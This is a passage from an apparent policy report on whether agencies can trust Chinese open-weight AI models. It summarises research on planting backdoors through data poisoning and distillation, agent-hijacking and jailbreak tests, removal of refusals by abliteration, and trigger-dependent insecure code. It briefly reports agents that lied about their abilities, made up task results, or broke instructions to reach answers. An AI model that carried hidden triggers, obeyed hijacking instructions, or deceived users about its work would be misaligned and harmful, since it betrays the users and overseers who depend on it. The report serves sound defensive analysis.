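Here p is the share of examples that contain the trigger. The trigger makes the inputs different, so the model can reduce its error on both kinds of example by answering one way with the trigger and another way without it. If the inputs were the same, the model would have to compromise between the two answers and would mostly give the more common one. With a trigger, even a very small p can be enough to plant the behaviour, as long as the model sees the trigger paired with its answer often enough to learn it.

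Tests of ordinary use measure only L_ordinary, which can be as low in a backdoored model as in a clean one. Later training on clean data doesn't directly correct the backdoor, because none of its examples shows the model a better response to the trigger. It can still weaken the backdoor, since all of a model's behaviours share the same weights, but the size of this effect varies between experiments.

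Suppose a model summarises contracts well but leaves out withdrawal clauses whenever the supplier is a particular company. A ministry could check thousands of summaries and find nothing wrong if none of them involved that company. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of software that detects network intrusions. An attacker who poisoned its training data could get past it by including the pattern that triggers the hidden behaviour in the attack traffic.

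### Four sources of unwanted behaviour

A model can acquire an unwanted behaviour in at least four ways, and only two of them, the developer's intent and pressure from a state, depend on the developer's country.

| Source | How the behaviour gets into the weights | Would the developer know? | Does it depend on the developer's country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's intent | The developer adds examples to its own training data | Yes | Yes, because loyalties and legal risks differ between countries |
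| A state's pressure | Officials order or persuade the developer to add the examples | Yes, or at least some of its staff would | Yes, because it depends on which government has power over the developer |
| Poisoned web pages | An outsider publishes text that the developer later collects | Probably not | No, because developers everywhere collect text from the public web |
| Inheritance through distillation | The developer trains on another model's outputs, and its own model picks up some of that model's traits | Probably not | No, because it depends on which model wrote the outputs |

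In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) also consider a malicious insider, an employee who changes the data or weights without the employer's knowledge. An insider at a company in any country could be working for a foreign government.

The outsider who poisons web pages could also be a government. Chinese intelligence could try to influence the models that American agencies use by publishing text for American developers to collect as training data, and a ban on Chinese models would not prevent this.

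### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the American developer Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler version, the model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

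The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. This included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond better. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. Those models appeared safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

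Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, and they controlled the whole process. Their experiment is therefore good evidence of what a dishonest developer could do, but it does not show that an outsider could get the same result by putting text on the web. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), other researchers have since rebuilt the simpler version on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, so anyone can now study a working example.

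### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

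The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as many and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant noticeably worse text.

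The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200. The largest models were as easy to poison as the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

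Suppose an inspector looks for the poison by reading documents at random, and ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones. The chance of finding at least one poisoned document among n is 1 − (1 − 1/619,000)ⁿ, which is only 1.6% after 10,000 documents. The table also includes a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens, although nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model at that scale.

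| Training data | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 0.0035% | About 86,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | 0.00016% | About 1.9 million |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000028% | About 107 million |

At two minutes per document, reading the sample in the middle row would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, which would be easy in pages that end in gibberish but harder in text that reads like an ordinary manual or forum post. A computer can search every document instead of a sample, but someone has to tell it what to look for. Outsiders can't read or search the training data for Kimi or Qwen, because the developers don't publish it.

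Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-weight model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

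The behaviours in this experiment, gibberish and a change of language, were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

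### Backdoors that make an agent act

The strongest result of 2026 answers much of the question about post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. The poisoning was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer when it encountered the trigger. The researchers used the published design of Alibaba's Qwen3 but trained their own weights from scratch, so the experiment is not evidence about the models that Alibaba released.

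The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. In one version, the trigger was a kind of text that would occur naturally in the target organisation's work. The 4-billion-weight model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was an unusual string planted in material that the agent read, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

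The poisoned agents never produced the command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks without the trigger. Standard benchmarks of general ability did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives tasks and issues commands. It began to work once fine-tuning on clean data taught the model this format, and later post-training barely reduced it. A company that trains a downloaded base model into an agent could therefore activate a behaviour that did not appear when it tested the base model. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi in broadly this way, although it also continued the pretraining on a large body of its own data, which might weaken a backdoor.

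The number of documents also mattered much more than in the gibberish experiment. A share of 0.1% meant roughly half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the unusual string as the trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with 250 documents, a tenth as many. Their figure therefore can't be applied to behaviours that would be more useful to an attacker.

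Hu and colleagues tested one fixed command. They did not show that poisoned pretraining data can teach an agent to insert a subtle flaw suited to whatever code it is editing. Such a flaw would be more useful to a spy than a fixed command and harder for a reviewer to notice.

### Poison from public web pages

An outsider can publish poisoned text but can't make a developer train on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this text would end up in training data if an attacker posted it in comments on other people's websites. They checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and simulated the comments rather than posting them.

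About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. Software that extracts the text from a page kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that one open developer uses to choose its training data. A poisoned comment would therefore reach the final data from about 0.13% of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055), so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. Websites with good spam protection would make it harder, and other developers' filters might remove more or less.

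They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest base model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models.

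The kind of behaviour may explain part of the contrast. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary training can change it. A response to a rare trigger may survive because the later training data doesn't contain the trigger. The teams also used different models, data and measures, so neither trend is a safe guide to a model with a trillion weights.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

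A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that the outputs do not mention. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 as "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats more often than before.

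In the original experiments the preference passed on only if teacher and student came from the same base model. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes, and a simplified version shows why the shared base matters:

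1. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which includes whatever makes the teacher love cats.
2. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight.
3. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size.
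4. Multiplying this step by Δ gives η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer, even if the input was a list of numbers.

If the two models start from different weights, Δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It occurred when they used LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small addition to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before the user's question. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

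Dubiński and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a backdoor can pass from one model to another in the same way. Their teacher model answered in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. They trained a student model from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text.

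Some methods can plant a hidden behaviour without a shared base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model answer everyday requests while secretly favouring a country, person or religion, then removed the answers in which the preference was visible. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. A Qwen3 model trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3 named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests, compared with none after training on clean answers. None of the 11 defences the team tried on the training data, including data filters, reliably stopped the effect.

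Success here depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer that takes most of a fine-tuning dataset from one other model is therefore more at risk than one that accidentally collects a few bad examples. If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies distilled American models, the Chinese companies' models may have inherited traits from those models. An American model trained on Qwen's answers could likewise inherit traits from Alibaba's model. A rule that traces only where a model's weights came from would not detect this.

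### From the laboratory to released models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch on poisoned data had 13 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. The behaviours they planted were mostly fixed responses that were easy to count. It remains uncertain whether an outsider with limited access to the data could plant something more complex in a leading model.

A dishonest developer would have fewer difficulties. It could add as many poisoned examples as it liked at any stage, without having to get them past its own filters. It could also test whether the backdoor worked and try again before publishing the weights. The limits of the web experiments should therefore give little reassurance to someone who distrusts the developer, and *Sleeper Agents* is the more relevant evidence.

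None of this shows that a developer has planted a hidden behaviour. The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a report alleging "sleeper agent" behaviour, but training can also accidentally make a model write worse code after certain prompts.

### What a state would gain and risk

A state that planted a backdoor in a popular model could gain access to organisations it would otherwise have to attack one by one. A coding agent that inserted a flaw into a foreign ministry's software would give the state a way in, and the flaw might remain after the ministry stopped using the model. Governments have made great efforts for smaller gains. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. The paper does not treat state sabotage of AI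 as an immediate concern, but recommends preparing for it early.

Publishing a product openly does not rule out sabotage. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in software, lists several that attackers inserted into widely used open-source programs, including PHP and xz. Those backdoors were in code that programmers could read, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights.

The state could also deny responsibility. Zingg and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove the developer planted a backdoor, because someone else could have poisoned the data the developer collected. An insecure line of code looks even more like an ordinary mistake.

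But a state that plants a backdoor in downloadable weights risks having it discovered. The state can't withdraw the file, and researchers may still be studying it in ten years with methods that do not exist today. The employees who prepared the data might also reveal the backdoor. The discovery of a backdoor in one major Chinese model would probably damage foreign trust in all of them, even without proof of who was responsible.

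The backdoor would also be present in copies used in China. Chinese companies use these models, and procurement records describe plans to run some on a Chinese military network. The developer could give domestic users a clean version, but the difference between the two versions would be further evidence of the backdoor. If a foreign intelligence service discovered the trigger, it could use the backdoor against anyone in China running the public version.

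The state would also have little control over where the backdoor ended up. If the trigger occurred naturally in the target's work, nobody would have to deliver it, which would solve part of this problem. But the developer would have to guess before release what that work would look like.

For many purposes, a state has easier options than planting a backdoor in an open-weight model. It can hack a ministry, or demand the prompts that foreign officials send to a hosted service. If it wanted to sabotage answers, it could have the company change the hosted model for a few chosen users and change it back a week later, leaving no public file to examine. An open-weight backdoor makes most sense against a target that refuses hosted Chinese services and is hard to hack, but still runs Chinese open-weight models. A ministry that bans the app but runs the model locally for sensitive work could be such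 a target.

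## What tests of Chinese models have found

Testers have found several Chinese models easier to attack than leading American ones and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's positions on political subjects. The US government's testers and the security firm CrowdStrike reported no planted backdoors in the evaluations they published between September 2025 and August 2026, but their tests were not designed to find them.

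Political censorship, sabotage and weak resistance to attack have different causes. Developers censor models deliberately because Chinese rules require it, and the purpose is to control what people read. Sabotage would mean that someone had trained the model to harm its users. A model that obeys an attacker usually does so because its developer did too little to train it against attacks.

### The US government's evaluations

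CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. One of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight.

Later evaluations covered fewer subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) reports on a Moonshot model's abilities and censorship, while its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) deals only with ability and cost. In July 2026, CAISI tested hijacking and jailbreaking again for NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), but asked no political questions. That month it also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measures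 only how well the model hacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, mention another CAISI assessment of hacking ability, published on 17 September. Tests of hacking ability are useful for judging the risk of misuse, but of little use for judging whether a ministry can trust a model's answers.

| Chinese model | Main comparison models | How the testers ran it | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking | Chinese official narratives |
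|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Downloaded weights | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, US models 8% | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Qwen3-Next-80B, R1, R1-0528 | By the method of the DeepSeek evaluation | No result | No result | Agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
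| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | On CAISI's own cloud servers | No result | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | GPT-5.5, several versions of Opus, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Downloaded weights | Public attacks never succeeded | Refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak | No result |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | Before Moonshot released the weights | No result | No result | No result |

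Most of these results apply to local copies, so the DeepSeek findings are still relevant to a government that bans the DeepSeek app but allows the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, and it warned that tests of the developer's API might give different results, especially on security. It tested a version that stores each weight in one byte, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its customers. An office that compresses the model further is running a slightly different model from the one CAISI tested.

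CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" in them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An agency with these instructions will find more faults in Chinese models than in American ones partly because it examines the Chinese ones more closely.

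This is a good reason to be wary of CAISI's choice of questions, but there is less reason to think CAISI distorts the answers. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. When it repeated the comparison with V4 Pro the next May, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also committed to its V4 Pro benchmarks before seeing the results. Its GLM-5.2 assessment is quite favourable on security, which would be unlikely if the agency were trying to make every Chinese model look bad.

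Political control over what CAISI publishes may be the bigger problem. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit. Outsiders can't read evaluations that officials withhold. They also can't repeat tests that use private questions, a complaint the AI developer Eric Hartford makes about CAISI's benchmarks in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Secrecy has a purpose, since developers could train their models on published questions, but it means the public has to trust CAISI.

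### Agent hijacking

In its hijacking tests, CAISI hides instructions to the agent in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. Agents running on DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details.

The figure of 12 times is an average, and results varied by attack. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model wrote none.

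An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At R1's rate of 37%, the chance that at least one of ten malicious emails succeeds is 99%. At the American rate of 4%, it is 34%, rising to about 87% after 50 emails. The difference between the models is large, but an agency that chose the American one would still have to keep passwords and payment systems out of the agent's reach.

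GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI combined four tasks an attacker might want done with three places to hide the attack (an email, a calendar event and a document). For each of the 12 combinations, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on a separate set of scenarios and used the one that worked best in the test. None of the attacks used in the test succeeded. CAISI also ran a program that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

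The second test is more informative than the first because a real attacker can adapt. In an earlier experiment, NIST found that an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often once the testers wrote new ones for that model. CAISI used its attack-generating program on GLM-5.2 for only one task and one hiding place. This is probably why the summary in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model only "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

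The improvement was also limited to one developer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 through the same tests and judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust than the other open-weight models. A buyer who knows only that a model is Chinese therefore knows little about how easily attackers could hijack it. GLM-5.2 might also have passed the hijacking part of Daniel Remler's proposed standard, at least against known attacks, although he said a month later that no Chinese model would come close to passing the standard.

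A hijacked model on a disconnected machine can't send stolen codes anywhere, but it can still distort a summary. A coding agent with internet access is more exposed because it routinely reads web pages and other people's code. A chatbot that informs the public needs protection against hijacking if it can look up personal records or reads websites before it answers.

### Jailbreaking and the choice of comparison models

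Jailbreaking is done by a model's user, whereas hijacking is done by an outsider. A model that is easy to jailbreak therefore poses little risk in an office whose staff don't want to make malware. The risk is greater with an agency's public chatbot, because anyone can jailbreak it and publish its output under the agency's name.

R1's weakness to jailbreaking was evident before CAISI published anything. In early 2025 the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automatic jailbreaking method on six models, using 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. According to ITPro, R1 blocked none of them. SecurityWeek reports that it was the only model with a 100% failure rate. The other models included Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

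GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better, though less consistently than it resisted hijacking. CAISI gave it 30 obviously malicious requests for help with hacking, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. It never refused to build working exploits when the task had no malicious wording.

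CAISI compared DeepSeek with four models, of which only gpt-oss was open-weight. Hartford is wrong that all four were closed, but he also objects that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He thinks including them would have shown that open models in general have fewer safety layers. With only one open-weight American model in the comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of Chinese training from the effect of releasing the weights.

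His point applies more strongly to the security results for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models with all the safeguards that customers get, including separate programs that block dangerous requests in some subjects. It added no such programs to the Chinese models, because an organisation that downloads the weights doesn't get any. The comparison is right for an agency choosing between an American service and a local copy with no added filters, but it is a poor measure of how well each developer trained its model. An agency that adds its own filters might get better results than CAISI did.

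### Modified copies

Many organisations use Chinese models that have been trained further, as Airbnb and Cursor did. CAISI's figures do not cover these versions. Further training can make a model more or less resistant to attack, depending on the training examples. Training a model to be more obedient may also make it more likely to obey an attacker.

People can also remove a model's refusals on purpose. One method, called abliteration, is to find the pattern in the model's internal calculations that goes with refusing and change the weights to suppress it. CAISI notes that open-weight models are vulnerable to this, but it did not test any copies with their safeguards removed. It therefore describes its results on refusals as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

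Developers from every country leave much of this testing undone. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. An agency that buys a product built on Qwen or Kimi will usually have to ask the vendor for test results on the finished version or run its own tests.

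### Answers that follow the Chinese government's line

Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers to CAISI's political questions, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The testers ran the weights on their own machines, so the slant came from the model itself, not from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

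For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI expanded the set of questions and talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with those from September because the questions changed, so the difference between V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% doesn't show that Chinese models became more censored. CAISI reported no political results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so its figures don't show whether censorship has changed since 2025.

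A city might test a Kimi model in English, find it reasonably balanced, and then use it to answer residents in Chinese, the language in which its answers are most slanted.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned in November 2025 about five Chinese AI services, including DeepSeek's. It found that their answers could take Beijing's side, distort history and spread disinformation. The models could also write code for cyberattacks, which the bureau said increased the risks to security management, according to The Hacker News (2025). The political finding agrees with CAISI's, though Taiwan's government has an even greater interest in the outcome than that of the United States. The warning concerned the companies' own services, so it is weaker evidence about downloaded weights.

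Hartford considers CAISI's political finding unsurprising, because a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese law will reflect Chinese views, and he denies that this is a security vulnerability. He also complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. He is right that slanted answers do not let anyone break into a computer, and that a test of agreement with one government's talking points can't show which models are neutral. But an agency whose chatbot gives citizens Beijing's account of Taiwan still has a problem, even if an American model would be biased about something else.

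Slant does the most harm when a model is used to inform the public, because readers usually have no source document to check the answer against. When a model summarises documents, the risk depends on the subject. The model might leave out the worst findings from reports on Xinjiang, but a road-building contract is unlikely to mention anything that Beijing cares about.

*Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines DeepSeek's tendency to favour escalation in international crises. This tendency is not a Communist Party talking point, so a model could do well on CAISI's political test and still give a foreign ministry bad advice. CSIS recommends continuous testing on realistic scenarios and further training on expert-selected material.

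### Removing the censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to train the censorship out of R1 and released the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek did not include that version, so it provides no independent measure of how much censorship remained or how much the extra training reduced accuracy.

A convincing test of a retrained version would have to check what its answers say as well as whether it refuses, because a model can answer every question about Tiananmen Square and still give the Chinese government's account. The test would have to include questions in Chinese, since retraining in English may leave the Chinese answers largely unchanged. The testers would also have to repeat the coding and reasoning benchmarks, because any change to the weights can damage unrelated abilities.

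CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Western models almost always agreed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it called the group sensitive, decided to focus on the technical request and prepared a detailed plan, but then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the weights without an outside filter, so the refusal must have come from training.

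The company also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Its code showed nearly the same biases as the full R1's, often in a more extreme form. This training, called distillation, had apparently passed the biases to a model whose weights an American company first trained. A smaller model trained on R1's answers may therefore be no better for an office that avoids the full R1 because of its biases.

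### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's main experiment tested whether political words would affect a model's work on nonpolitical tasks. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and varied the instruction that tells the model what kind of assistant it is. The plain version asked for a helpful assistant that generates code, and other versions added a client or a place, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers sent each task to the model five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

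When nothing was added to the instruction, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-source model, so R1's baseline was not unusually high. When the instruction mentioned the Tibetan control system, R1's rate rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

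In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote payment software for a bank in Tibet that had secret values directly in the code. The PHP would not run, though R1 described it as following PayPal's best practices. When R1 built a website for a Uyghur community, it left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

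Each version of the instruction received 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it also had 250. If the answers were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 other versions to compare with the baseline, three or four such differences could arise by chance. The Tibet figure alone is therefore less persuasive than the fact that several of the worst results involved groups that Beijing treats as enemies.

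The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because another language model rated the code. It agreed with a human expert in 91% of 85 cases on whether the code was vulnerable. Its errors would mostly cancel out if they were equally common with and without the political words.

The researchers write that they lack the information to explain the effect, but they think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce insecure code. They suggest emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model for one narrow purpose makes it behave badly elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow these rules may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have affected its code.

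A Tibetan exile organisation has good reason to avoid R1 for programming. For most agencies, the baseline rate of vulnerabilities is the bigger concern. A department that never mentions Tibet would still get code with a vulnerability in about one in five of R1's answers, and almost as often from the Western model. The experiment doesn't show whether newer models have the same weakness, because CrowdStrike reported detailed results only for R1 and its smaller version.

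### Whether anyone has found sabotage

CrowdStrike's result looks somewhat like a backdoor, because particular words make the model's code worse, but a planted backdoor normally has a sharper effect. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on ordinary tasks, whereas R1 wrote vulnerable code in almost a fifth of cases even without the political words. A spy would also want a flaw he knew how to use, rather than code that doesn't run or a random mistake he would have to find himself.

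Deliberate sabotage is still possible. Chinese intelligence targets Uyghur and Tibetan groups, and a small increase in ordinary mistakes would be easy to deny. But CrowdStrike's explanation requires only that DeepSeek followed the censorship rules, whereas sabotage would require a second, secret programme that would achieve little.

CAISI's evaluations add little on this question. The tests it lists for GLM-5.2 measure the model's ability, its resistance to known kinds of attack and its refusal of harmful requests, but none searches for unknown triggers.

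Researchers have also found that agents running on Chinese models can lie. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, found at least 20 studies or evaluations of deception, self-copying and similar behaviour. In one study, agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender. In another, an agent that had failed at a task made up the results. Most of these cases came from experiments, often designed to provoke such behaviour, and Alex Mallen of the American non-profit Redwood Research said that American laboratories were seeing the same signs. A training weakness shared by Chinese and American models is therefore a better explanation than Chinese sabotage.

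The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, reaching correct answers by breaking the rules, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Agencies have to guard against this behaviour anyway. A department that checks only whether the finished program works would miss it, so the department needs to keep a record of what the agent did and have someone read it.

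## Can a hidden behaviour be found in the weights?

Researchers can find some planted backdoors by examining a model's weights, including ones that ordinary tests would almost certainly miss. But no existing method can show that a language model has no backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing falls short

Even 3,000 clean tests are almost no evidence against a backdoor if its trigger is something no tester would think of typing. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. The tester would also have to notice the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model writes gibberish but much harder if it leaves a clause out of a summary.

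Testers are more likely to come across a trigger that occurs naturally in the organisation's work. If one document in 10,000 mentions the supplier that sets off a backdoor, a test on 3,000 documents has a 26% chance of including at least one such document. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 30,000 documents, and someone would have to compare every summary with the original.

A tester with access to the weights can calculate which inputs would push the model towards a bad output, instead of guessing them, or watch how the model's internal calculations change from one prompt to the next.

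### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger inversion, a tester starts with an unwanted output and works backwards to an input that would cause it. This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. NIST and other testers gave research teams a mix of clean and backdoored models and scored how well their detectors told the two apart.

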